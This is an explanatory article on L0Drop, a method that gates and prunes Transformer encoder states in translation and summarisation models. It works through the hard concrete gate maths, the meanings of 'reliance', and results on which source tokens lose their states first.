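# Gating and pruning encoder states to find out what translation and summarisation models rely on

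## Encoder states, source words and what it means to rely on them

Researchers have long used two-part neural networks for translation and summarisation. The encoder turns the input text into a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of the text, and the decoder uses those vectors to generate the output one piece at a time.

The decoder may not need all of the encoder's vectors. In *On Sparsifying Encoder Outputs in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2020) multiplied each vector by a gate, a number from 0 to 1, and trained the gates together with the model under a penalty for every gate that stayed open. They called this gating layer L0Drop. The open gates mark the words the model relies on only if each vector stands for a word and "relies on" has one meaning, and neither is safe to assume.

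### How a sentence passes through the model

Take the English sentence "Yesterday she did not sign the sublease." A German translator might write "Gestern hat sie den Untermietvertrag nicht unterschrieben."

The model first splits the English into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. Earlier neural systems typically had lists of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no entry for anything rarer. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) let the list include pieces of words. Its method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare ones stay in pieces. In a toy example, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen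 word "lower" into "low" and "er". A translation model might likewise split "sublease" into "sub" and "lease" and leave the other words whole. The example then has ten tokens, counting the full stop and the end-of-sentence marker that many systems add.

What happens next follows the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Each token becomes a vector (of 512 numbers in the base version), to which the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The ten vectors then go through six encoder layers. In each layer a step called self-attention lets every position take in information from every other. A position computes a query, and all positions supply a key and a value. The dot products of the query with the keys, scaled and normalised, give weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the values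 under those weights. For all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Eight attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned projections. The layer then adds the position's old vector back in, so that the token's own content is not simply overwritten, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately.

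The last layer's output is a row of ten vectors, the encoder states. They are complete before the decoder writes its first word.

The decoder also has six layers. Each one attends to the target tokens already written and then to the encoder states, and the second of these steps is cross-attention. Here the query comes from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder states. What one head reads at one output step is therefore a weighted sum,

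r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₀v₁₀,

with one weight and one value for each encoder state. After "Gestern hat sie den", large weights on the states at "sub" and "lease" would help the decoder to begin "Untermietvertrag". At a later step it needs the negation, and the weights can shift. The words it has already written matter as well: "hat" makes a participle at the end of the German sentence very likely, whatever the decoder reads from the source at that point.

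### An encoder state is not a word

"The state for *not*" is shorthand for the encoder state at the position of "not". After six rounds of self-attention, that state also contains a lot of information from other words.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much of an encoder state comes from the token at its own position. At each layer, they split a position's new vector into the parts contributed by each position, scored each part by how close it was to the whole vector, and multiplied the scores through the layers. In a six-layer German-English model, 41% of the contribution to a final encoder state came from the token at the same position. In a twelve-layer multilingual model, the share was above 47%. By this measure, more than half of an average encoder state comes from other tokens.

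For BERT, a Transformer with an encoder and no decoder, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found heavier mixing. Their measure was the gradient, that is, how strongly the vector at one position responds to a small change in each input token. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of positions held a vector to which some other token contributed more than their own. And yet the original token remained recoverable from 93% of the final vectors, by a learned linear map and a search for the nearest match. (The search covered only the tokens of the same input, 58 on average, which makes the task easier than it sounds.)

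The percentages from the two papers are not comparable, since the models, the training and the measures all differ. Both findings can still hold, because a vector can identify its token without consisting mostly of that token. When a gate keeps the state at "sign", it therefore keeps "sign" and whatever else the encoder has put there. Brunner and colleagues found that the added context came mostly from nearby tokens, at every depth. If translation encoders behave the same way, the extra information in the state at "sign" most likely comes from "not", "did" and "the".

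### Four places to put a mask

One way to find out what a translation depends on is to block something and see whether the output changes. A Transformer has at least four things to block, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

If a researcher deletes an input token such as "not", the encoder never receives it, and every encoder state changes because every position would have attended to that token. Later parts of the model can only infer the missing word from context. Zhang and colleagues contrast their gates with earlier text classifiers by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, which dropped input words to show readers which words the classifier had used.

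Or the researcher can let the encoder read the whole sentence and then block one encoder state from reaching the decoder, as a closed gate does. The other nine states are unchanged and still contain whatever they took in from the blocked position. In the base Transformer, the decoder loses the blocked state in all six layers, in all eight heads of each layer, and at every output step.

Blocking a single attention weight is far more local. With six decoder layers and eight heads, each encoder state receives 48 cross-attention weights at every output step, or 576 over a twelve-token translation. Setting one to zero leaves 575 other routes by which the decoder can read the same state. In 2019, Correia, Niculae and Martins built a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero, but as Zhang and colleagues observe, the zeros differ from one output step to the next, and the decoder still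 needs access to all the states. Attention weights are also hard to interpret. Brunner and colleagues proved that when an input is longer than the dimension of an attention head (64 in BERT), infinitely many different sets of weights can produce the same output. Ferrando and colleagues found that translation models direct attention to uninformative source tokens, such as the final punctuation mark, when the prediction draws on the target words already generated. A large weight may therefore mean that the decoder is taking very little from the source.

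The last candidate is a component, such as an attention head. In 2019, Voita and colleagues pruned heads with the same kind of penalty that L0Drop later applied to encoder states. Brunner and colleagues cite that work among findings that only a small number of heads have a relevant effect on the output. A pruned head is removed for every sentence, so the result is about the model's components and doesn't show which words of a given sentence mattered.

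Removing a token or state also requires choosing what to put in its place. Multiplying a vector by zero assumes that a zero vector carries no information. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this a strong assumption and use a learned baseline vector instead.

### Three meanings of "relies on"

Suppose someone claims that a translation model relies on "not" in the example sentence. This could mean any of the following.

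1. *Input reliance*: the translation changes if "not" is absent from the input.
2. *State reliance*: the translation changes if "not" stays in the input, the model's weights stay as they are, and the decoder does not receive the encoder state at that position.
3. *Need after retraining*: the translation gets worse without that state even when the encoder and decoder have had further training in which to adapt to its absence.

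The claim that a retrained model could do without the state contradicts only the last of these three.

The example sentence is enough to distinguish the three. The behaviour described here is invented, though nothing in the architecture rules it out. If we delete "not" from the input, the model translates a sentence in which she signed, so there is input reliance. If we instead keep the word and withhold only the state at its position, "nicht" still appears in the German, because the encoder has already copied the negation into the state at "sign", where the decoder can read it. The translation therefore depends on the word but not on the state at the word's position.

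The reverse can happen with "did". Without it, the input reads "Yesterday she not sign the sublease." This is bad English, but "yesterday" places the event in the past and "not" supplies the negation, so a robust model may well produce the same German sentence. In that case there is no input reliance on "did". When the sentence is intact, however, the encoder may have gathered the tense and the negation at the position of "did", and the decoder may have learned to read both from there. Withholding that state could then remove "nicht" from the German, even if deleting the word itself would not.

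If this second model is trained further with the state at "did" always closed, the encoder can learn to place the tense and the negation at "sign" instead, which the literature on gates calls rerouting. After enough training, the translation is as good as it was at the start. The original model relied on the state at "did", even though the retrained model doesn't need it.

Need after retraining implies state reliance, at least where reliance means that quality falls without the state. If a model translates just as well without a given state, the state is already dispensable and no retraining is necessary. However, a model can rely on a state that it would not need after retraining, as the example of "did" shows. Input reliance and state reliance do not imply each other.

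Even a clean result on input reliance can mislead about what a model used. De Cao and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies whether a string of digits contains more 8s than 1s. One can usually reduce the string to a single 8 without changing the answer. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, which would have been impossible without counting all the 8s and 1s. The removed digits look superfluous only once the answer is known, and the network could not have determined in advance which ones to skip. De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias.

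### Measuring the change, and crediting it

All three meanings refer to the output changing or getting worse, so experimenters have to choose how to measure that. They usually score translations with BLEU, which Papineni (2002) describes in *Machine Translation Evaluation*. BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in professional human translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. For summaries, Zhang and colleagues use ROUGE-L, one of four measures in Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004). It scores a summary by the longest series of words that it shares with a human-written summary in the same order, gaps allowed.

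Both scores normally summarise a whole test set. If a model drops "nicht" from one sentence in a large test set, BLEU hardly moves, although the German now means the opposite of the English. So a finding that a model "can do without" certain encoder states usually means that the average score changed little, though individual translations may have changed a great deal.

An attribution assigns credit for a particular output to parts of the input or to internal states. The most direct way to produce one is erasure, which removes something and gives it credit if the prediction changes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that many papers had blurred. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For example, any bilingual reader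 will find it plausible that "nicht" comes from "not". This may also be faithful as a claim about input words, but as a claim about encoder states it is false of the model that took the negation from the encoder state at the position of "sign". Readers' approval cannot distinguish these cases, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation.

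The tests they describe are variations on erasure. One removes the parts that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the prediction gets worse (comprehensiveness). Another keeps only those parts and checks that the prediction stays the same (sufficiency). Heat maps over the input, and the tests for them, assume that parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and ordinary sentences often violate it. For example, "yesterday" and "did" both mark the past, so removing either one alone may change nothing. A method that removes one word at a time would then attribute the German past tense to neither.

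Jacovi and Goldberg do not think any method will pass such tests in every case, because an explanation is an approximation and someone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input.

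## How a gate between encoder and decoder is trained

L0Drop inserts its gates between the last encoder layer and the decoder. If xᵢ is the encoder state at position i and gᵢ is its gate, the decoder receives

gᵢxᵢ, where 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ 1.

A gate of 1 leaves an encoder state unchanged, and a gate of 0 sets every value in it to zero. The rest of the architecture stays the same.

Each gate depends on the state it multiplies. Zhang and colleagues give the model one additional vector, w, of the same length as an encoder state, and compute a score for each position:

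log αᵢ = xᵢ · w.

A high score makes an open gate likely, and a very negative score makes it unlikely. The value of w is learned in training, and the same w is used to score every position of every sentence. The states differ from sentence to sentence, so the gates do too, and the state at "the" may pass through in one sentence but not in another.

The score at each position does not depend directly on the other states. The decoder may need only one of the two past-tense markers, "yesterday" and "did", but the dot product at "did" does not take into account whether the gate at "yesterday" is open. Any such coordination has to come from self-attention in the encoder. The encoder can learn it because its weights are trained together with w. It can learn to produce a state that points along w, which opens the gate, or against w, which closes it.

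### Why a plain 0/1 gate gets no gradient

Gradient descent adjusts each learned number in a model according to the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. This doesn't work for a gate that can only be open or shut, because such a gate has no useful slope.

Suppose the gate is a biased coin that comes up open with probability σ(log α), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. A computer can toss this coin by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and opening the gate if log(u/(1−u)) + log α is above zero. With log α = 0 and u = 0.3, the sum is −0.85 and the gate stays shut. If log α rises to 0.1, the sum is −0.75 and the gate is still shut. The decoder receives the same input and the loss doesn't change, so the slope of the loss with respect to log α is zero. The gate jumps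 from 0 to 1 when log α reaches about 0.85, and the slope is undefined at the jump. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) explains more generally that the usual way of differentiating through a random draw fails for discrete variables, because the function that turns the noise into an outcome is a step.

Trying every combination of gates is also impractical. Ten encoder states allow 1,024 masks, and a 400-token news article allows 2⁴⁰⁰.

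L0Drop's solution comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which aims to prune a network's weights during training. The paper considers three existing techniques. REINFORCE estimates the gradient from random draws, without differentiating through the gate. Its estimates vary a lot from draw to draw, and the remedies require auxiliary models or several passes through the network. The straight-through estimator ignores the gate's step when it computes the gradient, which makes the gradient biased. The third technique replaces the binary gate with a continuous variable that follows the concrete distribution. This gives a proper gradient, but the gate is never exactly zero, so the model still has to process a state even when a gate of 0.001 withholds nearly all of it.

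### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues kept the concrete variable and made exact zeros possible by stretching it and cutting off the ends. Maddison, Mnih and Teh had defined the variable in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016). In the notation of L0Drop, a gate takes three steps to compute from a random draw u:

s = σ((log(u/(1−u)) + log α) / β)

s̄ = (1 + 2ε)s − ε

g = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

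The first line replaces the coin toss's sharp threshold with a smooth curve. The temperature β controls the smoothness. As β approaches 0, the curve becomes a step again, and when β is below 1, most draws land near 0 or 1. The second line stretches the range from (0, 1) to (−ε, 1 + ε), and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The resulting hard concrete distribution has some probability at exactly 0, some at exactly 1, and the rest spread continuously between them.

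Zhang and colleagues use β = 2/3 and a stretch of ε = 0.1. Their list of settings gives ε = −0.1, as does the follow-up by Zhang, Titov and colleagues (2020), *Adaptive Feature Selection for End-to-End Speech Translation*, but the minus sign must be a slip because their definition requires ε to be above zero. A value of −0.1 would restrict the gate to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could never close. Louizos and colleagues describe the stretched interval by its two ends, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, and the stray sign probably comes from γ. Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, has the same two ends as its defaults and requires the lower end to be negative. All the figures below use ε = 0.1.

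With log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036, which stretching moves to −0.057 and clipping sets to 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, and a draw of 0.9 gives a gate of 1. The draw of 0.3, which was uninformative for the coin, gives a gate of 0.163. If log α rises to 0.1 with the same draw, the gate rises to 0.195. The decoder then receives slightly more of the state, the loss changes slightly, and the slope shows whether the change reduced the loss.

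The chance of an exact zero needs no simulation. The gate is 0 whenever s is at or below ε/(1 + 2ε). Working back through the sigmoid, this means that log(u/(1−u)) is at or below β log(ε/(1+ε)) − log α. Since u is uniform, the probability is

P(g = 0) = σ(β log(ε/(1+ε)) − log α).

With these settings the first term is −1.60, so P(g = 0) = σ(−1.60 − log α). Similarly, P(g = 1) = σ(log α − 1.60). As an invented example, suppose the states at "sign", "not" and "the" have log α of 3, 0 and −3.

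| State at | log α | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of exactly 1 | Chance of a value in between | Gate at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sign" | 3 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| "the" | −3 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0 |

Clipping brings back a little of the original problem. When a draw falls in the clipped region, the gate stays at 0 or 1 despite small changes in log α, so the translation loss provides no gradient through that gate. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the noise makes up for it, because the average gate value over many draws still changes smoothly with log α. For the state at "the", the gate is 0 in 80% of draws, but in the other 20% at least part of the state gets through, and its usefulness can affect the loss. At log α = −6, only about 1% of draws are open. Such a gate can still reopen in principle, but training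 will rarely provide evidence that it should.

### The penalty and the loss

Without some cost for open gates, the model would have little reason to close any. The L0 penalty charges for the expected number of gates that are not zero:

L₀(X) = Σᵢ [1 − P(gᵢ = 0)].

For the three states in the table, the expected number of open gates is 0.99 + 0.83 + 0.20, or about 2.02. The formula is smooth in log α, so it provides a gradient for every gate at every step, including gates whose current sampled value has been clipped.

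The penalty counts open gates regardless of how wide they are open. An L1 penalty would instead grow with the size of each value, so it would keep shrinking large values. The L0 penalty puts little pressure on a gate once it is firmly open. Its slope with respect to log α is the probability that the gate is open times the probability that it is closed, which is about 0.01 at log α = 3, 0.14 at 0 and 0.16 at −3. The slope peaks at 0.25 when the two probabilities are equal, at log α = −1.60. The pressure to close therefore falls mostly on gates that have a substantial chance of being either open or closed.

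The complete training loss for a source text X and its reference output Y is

L(X, Y) = E[−log p(Y | X, g)] + λL₀(X).

The first term is the ordinary loss of a translation model, the negative log probability of the reference translation, averaged over random draws of the gates. The weight λ sets the penalty for an open gate, and a larger λ closes more of them. At λ = 0.3, the value behind most of the headline results, a state whose gate is certain to be open adds 0.3 to the loss. If the first term is a sum over the whole translation, as in the formula, keeping that state is worthwhile only when it makes the reference at least 1.35 times as probable (e^0.3), given what the other open gates already supply. If "yesterday" and "did" indicate the same tense, each adds little once the other's gate is open, and the loss doesn't determine which of the two to keep.

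In the first term, L0Drop averages losses over the possible masks rather than probabilities, and this changes the result. Suppose that two masks are equally likely, and that the reference has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. L0Drop averages the two losses, 0.22 and 1.61, and gets 0.92. The average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the average probability, and Zhang and colleagues minimise it because random draws of the gates give unbiased estimates of its gradient. It is also stricter, since a mask that ruins the translation adds a large loss even if other masks do well. The model can reduce this loss by keeping the important gates almost always open or almost always closed, or by arranging its states so that the translation stays good under either mask.

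The loss trains the gate parameters w, the encoder and the decoder together, so if a state contains information that the decoder needs, training can either open that state's gate or leave it closed and move the information into a state that is open anyway. The penalty on open gates favours moving the information wherever the encoder can do so. Zhang and colleagues intend this, and describe L0Drop as forcing the Transformer to route information through a subset of its states.

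The decoder also adapts during training, and a powerful one could reconstruct the text even from poor representations. *Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Dynamic Capacity Slot Attention* (2021) uses the same gate equations to prune the "slots", or vectors, into which a model has condensed a string of characters. It deliberately limits the decoder to a single layer with a single attention head to avoid this problem. L0Drop uses a full six-layer Transformer decoder. Its goal is to produce good translations from fewer states, whether or not the remaining states are easy to interpret.

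Zhang and colleagues usually train an ordinary Transformer first, then insert the gates and continue training under the full loss. They use 300,000 steps before inserting the gates and 50,000 after for English-German, and 80,000 and 20,000 for news summaries. They say that the two stages mainly save effort, because one ordinary model can be the starting point for many values of λ. Training from scratch also works if λ rises gradually. With a linear increase to λ = 0.2 over 200,000 steps, the English-German model scored 27.03 BLEU, compared with 27.04 for the fine-tuned version.

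It helps to increase the penalty on open gates slowly. Early in training the states contain little of use, so closing their gates barely raises the loss, and a gate that closes early gets few chances to reopen. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) describe a similar failure in variational dropout, a related method for pruning weights, where large parts of a model could shut down before it had learned anything. Their experiments with the L0 penalty itself, also on weights, had mixed results. On an English-German Transformer, it gave some of the best results at low and moderate levels of pruning. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, they ran hundreds of experiments and got either a good model with nothing pruned or a pruned model that did about as well as guessing. Gating encoder states is a different use of the method, and L0Drop evidently trains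 well, but the smooth formulas do not guarantee successful training in general.

### From random gates to a fixed mask

Once training is over, the randomness goes. Following Louizos and colleagues, L0Drop drops the noise term and the temperature and computes each gate directly:

ĝ = min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1)).

For log α of 3, 0 and −3, this gives gate values of 1, 0.5 and 0, as shown in the last column of the table. The gate is exactly 0 when σ(log α) is at most 0.1/1.2, which means log α is about −2.40 or below, and exactly 1 when log α is about +2.40 or above. Zhang and colleagues report that most gates end up at 0 or 1, though some stay in between.

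The paper describes ĝ as an estimate of the gate's expected value, but the estimate is rough near 0 and 1. At log α = −3, the gate is open in a fifth of training draws and its true average is about 0.06, whereas ĝ is 0. Rounding down to 0 allows the state to be discarded. It also makes the model at test time slightly different from the one that was trained.

The difference can also go the other way. Gale and colleagues point out that a gate which is sometimes zero in training may never be zero at test time. With L0Drop's settings, a gate that is zero in 10% of training draws has a test value of 0.67, and one that is zero in 60% has a test value of 0.04. The test value reaches zero only when the gate is zero in at least about 69% of training draws. When Gale and colleagues applied the method to the weights of another image classifier, the model was sparse throughout training but had no zeros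 afterwards. The sparsity rates that Zhang and colleagues report don't have this problem, because they count exact zeros of ĝ, the gate that the decoder actually receives.

A state with a gate of 0.04 counts as retained in the sparsity rate, though it has very little influence. The decoder computes both the key and the value from the gated state, so the gate shrinks both the score that determines the state's attention weight and the value that this weight multiplies. A gate of 0.5, for example, reduces a score of 2 to 1 and halves the value. A state at half strength still has its numbers in their original proportions, and a decoder trained with the gates can learn to use it, so only a gate of exactly zero withholds the content completely.

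### What happens to the closed states

L0Drop lets the decoder skip the closed states almost entirely, but keeps a trace of them because the decoder was trained with those states still in the sequence as rows of zeros.

A closed encoder state is a row of zeros, so its key is zero and its dot product with any query is zero. The softmax exponentiates the scores before normalising them, so a score of 0 counts as e⁰ = 1 and the closed state still receives a share of the attention. Its value is also zero, so it adds nothing to the attention output passed to the decoder.

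The decoding algorithm keeps this effect and avoids most of the work. It first removes the states with ĝ = 0 and multiplies each of the others by its gate. Then it puts one zero vector in front of the shortened sequence and stores how many states the vector stands for. If c states are closed and the open ones have scores e₁, e₂ and so on, an open state gets the weight

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (c + Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)),

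and the zero vector gets c divided by the same sum. All zero rows have the same score, so merging them changes nothing in the result.

If four of six encoder states are closed, an attention head might give the two open ones scores of 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the closed states contribute 1 each, for a total of 14.11. The open states then get weights of 52% and 19%, and the remaining 28% goes to the zero vector. If the closed states were removed instead, the open ones would get 73% and 27%, which is the same ratio. The head's output with the closed states present is therefore the same mixture of the two values, scaled down to 72% of its length.

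The size of this reduction depends on the query. If the scores are 5 and 1, the zero vector gets only about 3% of the attention. If they are −1 and −2, it gets 89%, and the head takes almost nothing from the source. An ordinary Transformer has no equivalent, since it must spread its weights over states that all have content. The zero vector could absorb attention when the source matters little, as the final punctuation mark does in the models of Ferrando and colleagues, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

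The reduction also depends on how many states were pruned. With the same scores of 2 and 1 and eight closed states, the zero vector's share goes from 28% to 44%, and the vector that the head returns gets shorter. The decoder's input therefore varies with the number of closed states, even though their content is gone. This means information can leak through the pattern of the mask as well as pass through the states it keeps. For a sentence of ten tokens, the count has eleven possible values and can convey at most about 3.5 bits. The open states may also reveal where the gaps are, because the encoder received the position of every token. If the decoder could recover the whole pattern, the limit would be 10 bits. That is little compared with the content of even one state, but it could be enough to mark, say, whether a sentence is negated. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether their models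 use this information. Leaving out the zero vector at test time would stop the leak through the count, but the decoder would then work with attention weights that did not occur in training.

Zhang and colleagues use the shortened sequence to speed up decoding. The algorithm builds it once per sentence, and every decoder layer reuses it at every output step. The amount of computation in cross-attention then grows with the number of open states instead of the length of the source. Cross-attention takes only about a third of the decoder's time in their implementation, and sorting the states takes extra time, so the method saves time mainly when inputs and outputs are long.

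### One mask for every output word

The gates depend only on the encoder states, so they are all fixed before the decoder produces any output, and the algorithm can build the sequence once. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Happy families are all alike." and its six-token German translation. Three of the six encoder states stay open, and the decoder reads from the same three at all six output steps.

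A mask therefore cannot show which source position a particular output word depends on. Suppose the gate at "sign" is open in "Yesterday she did not sign the sublease." The decoder may need that state for "unterschrieben", "nicht", both, or "hat", and the mask looks the same in each case. An open gate indicates at most that the state was useful enough somewhere in the translation to justify the penalty for keeping it, and that penalty is the same whether the decoder needs the state for one word or all of them. A closed gate is more informative in this respect, because the decoder produced every word without that state's content.

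The gates also don't depend on which translation the decoder is writing. When Zhang and colleagues translate a sentence, the decoder extends four candidate translations in parallel. One candidate might place "gestern" early and another late, or they might contain different verbs and require different details from the source, but the decoder uses the same open states for all four.

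## The first reading: gates show which source words translation needs

A mask may mark the source positions that the translation as a whole depends on, although it can't tie a position to one particular output word. The argument for this reading starts from the training loss, which penalises every open gate equally, whatever token it belongs to. L0Drop also receives no information about parts of speech, word frequency or meaning. If the gates close much earlier at some kinds of token than at others, the difference must come from how much each encoder state helps to produce the reference translation.

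Zhang and colleagues had reason to expect that many encoder states would help very little. In an ordinary English-German Transformer, they averaged the cross-attention weights over all heads and layers, then added up the weight each source word received across the translation. The mean was 1.03, roughly as expected, since the weights for each output word sum to 1 and translations are about as long as their sources. But 49.7% of the source words received less than 0.6. This was only a hint, because attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses. Closing the gates is a better test because it removes the states, and translation quality drops if the model needs them.

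### How many states a translation model can lose

Zhang and colleagues used the base Transformer and two datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, with about 4.5 million English-German and 25 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. For each language pair, they repeated the 50,000 steps of fine-tuning with values of λ up to 1.5, in increments of 0.1, and recorded the sparsity rate and BLEU score. The table gives their main results, along with those of a model that reads single characters.

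| Task | λ | Sparsity rate | BLEU without gates | BLEU with gates | Decoding time without and with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 0.3 | 46.7% | 27.59 | 27.06 | 68.9 s, 68.4 s |
| Chinese-English | 0.3 | 39.1% | 21.10 | 20.80 | 116.3 s, 118.3 s |
| English-German, characters | 0.02 | 46.1% | 25.40 | 25.35 | 1,418 s, 1,186 s |

Closing almost half of the encoder states lowered English-German BLEU by 0.53, and closing 39.1% lowered Chinese-English BLEU by 0.30. The two language pairs use different versions of BLEU, so their scores are comparable only within a row. The curves of BLEU against sparsity look similar for both pairs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that compressibility depends little on the language, but two pairs that both involve English are weak evidence for this.

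Heavier pruning noticeably harms translation. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 3.0 BLEU when about 70% of the states are closed, a figure missing from the published version. Their abstract claims that models can lose 40–70% of their states without much harm, but the upper end of that range comes from summarisation. Translation models can lose only about half of their states without much harm.

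A second English-German result suggests that the closed states may have mattered even less than the half-point drop in BLEU implies. With λ = 0.2, the gates closed 31.7% of the states and the model scored 27.04, almost the same as with 46.7% closed. The score was therefore 0.55 BLEU lower with about a third of the states closed, and closing another 15% made no measurable difference. If the loss came from missing information, it should grow as more states are closed. Some of it may instead come from the gates' random noise in training, or from the extra training itself. Fine-tuning a model for the same 50,000 steps with all gates fixed open would help settle this, but the paper reports no such control. It also gives only one score for each setting, so differences of a few hundredths of a point are not meaningful.

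### Which tokens lose their states first

To find out which states survive, Zhang and colleagues ran a part-of-speech tagger over the English test sentences and sorted the tokens into six groups. Two groups held pieces of words that byte pair encoding had split, one for first pieces and one for all later pieces, whatever the word's part of speech. The other four were punctuation, function words (such as determiners, prepositions and conjunctions), content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and a small group of other tokens, such as numbers and symbols.

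In "Yesterday she did not sign the sublease.", the full stop is punctuation, "the" is a function word, and "sublease" is split into a first piece, "sub", and a later piece, "lease". "Yesterday" and "sign" are content words. So are "did" and "not", because taggers label "did" as a verb and "not" as an adverb. A finding about content words therefore also covers auxiliary verbs and negation, which many linguists would class as function words.

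As the sparsity rate rises, the gates close the states at punctuation first, then those at function words. Content words mostly keep their states until about half of all states are gone. At that point, their own sparsity rate starts to climb steeply and BLEU drops steeply. When a word is split into pieces, the gates close the states at later pieces far more readily than the state at the first piece. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the first piece to represent the whole word, so the state at "sub" would represent the whole of "sublease".

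The steep drop in BLEU when the gates start to close at content words is the best evidence that surviving states mark what the decoder needs. But the tokens that proved easy to prune (punctuation, function words, later pieces, and two small classes, modal verbs and the "there" of "there is") make up 46.4% of the English training text. Once around half the states are pruned, few easy tokens are left and further pruning has to reach the others. BLEU might therefore fall because content words matter more, or because too few states of any kind are left. The type of token does seem to matter, because when Zhang and colleagues closed states by fixed rules, closing those of rare words lowered BLEU more than closing a similar share at frequent words.

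The translation still needs the pruned words. BLEU counts "den" as much as "Untermietvertrag", and articles, prepositions and commas are among the most frequent items in German text, so a model that could no longer place them correctly would lose far more than half a point. The German function words must therefore come out mostly as before, even though many of the states at the English ones are closed. The decoder can supply some of them from its knowledge of German, since the grammar requires a comma before a subordinate clause and verbs often determine the preposition that follows. But German grammar allows both "den Untermietvertrag" and "einen Untermietvertrag" as the thing she failed to sign, so the decoder needs the English source to choose between them.

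### Single characters

A model that reads characters has many more encoder states per sentence, and each represents much less of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore lowered λ to 0.02 for their character model, so keeping a state is worth the penalty if it makes the reference translation 1.02 times as probable, down from 1.35 times. Even with this small penalty, the gates closed on 46.1% of the characters, and the model lost only 0.05 BLEU.

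The gates closed at 89.2% of the spaces. If spaces make up roughly a sixth of English text, they account for about a third of the closed states. Within words, the gates closed more often on characters near the end than on those near the beginning. This matches the subword model, where the gates kept the first pieces of words more often than later ones, and is some evidence that the earlier result doesn't depend on how byte pair encoding splits words. Zhang and colleagues found no other pattern specific to characters.

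A model can still need the spaces in its input even when their gates are closed. Without spaces, "not able", "no table" and "notable" are the same string. The encoder presumably uses the space to tell the words apart, and the decoder then doesn't need a separate vector for it.

The character model also started more than two BLEU points below the subword model, so the tiny loss doesn't make it competitive. Its decoding became 1.20 times as fast, while the subword models hardly sped up. The character model still took about 17 times as long as the gated subword model to translate the same test set.

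Cherry, Foster and colleagues had already compressed the encoder states of a character model in *Revisiting Character-Based Neural Machine Translation with Capacity and Compression* (2018). They used conditional computation, in which a network learns which steps it can skip. Zhang and colleagues note that this earlier work found the same trade-off, with translations getting worse as compression increased, and claim that L0Drop compresses more with almost no loss of quality. They report no scores for the older method, however, so their paper doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the gates rather than from other differences between the systems.

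### Why frequent words are cheap to compress

Zhang and colleagues had expected frequent words to be easier to compress because they carry less information. In Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. "The", for example, accounts for 5.2% of the tokens in a corpus that Qin and Van Durme (2023) analysed in *Nugget*, so it carries 4.3 bits, while a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens carries 16.6.

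These figures ignore context, which lowers them further. Between "sign" and "sublease", English allows little besides "the", "a", "her" or "this". If the four were equally likely, specifying one would take 2 bits. An encoder that has to do without the state at "the" can easily fit 2 bits into the 512 numbers of a neighbouring state, but it would have to move many more bits to store "sublease" in the state at "the".

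The same argument may explain why the gates prune the later pieces of words, even though those pieces come from rarer words. Only some pieces can plausibly follow "sub", and fewer still in a sentence about signing something, so "lease" adds less there than it would on its own. The last letters of a word are also easier to guess than the first. Johansen, Hansen and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Characters and Hierarchical Encoding*, saw something similar in a translation model without gates. The model appeared to compress a common word into a single vector and represent rare ones, such as names and places, character by character, though they based this on looking at plots of the decoder's attention, not on a measurement.

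The loss measures probability in natural logarithms, so a penalty of λ = 0.3 equals 0.43 bits. If the decoder found "den" and "einen" equally likely without any information from "the", it would lose a full bit on the reference translation when that gate closed, more than twice the penalty for keeping it open. Training would favour the open gate, unless the encoder could pass that information through another position. So when a gate at "the" closes in a well-trained model, the most likely explanations are that the decoder could guess the article or that it gets the information from another position.

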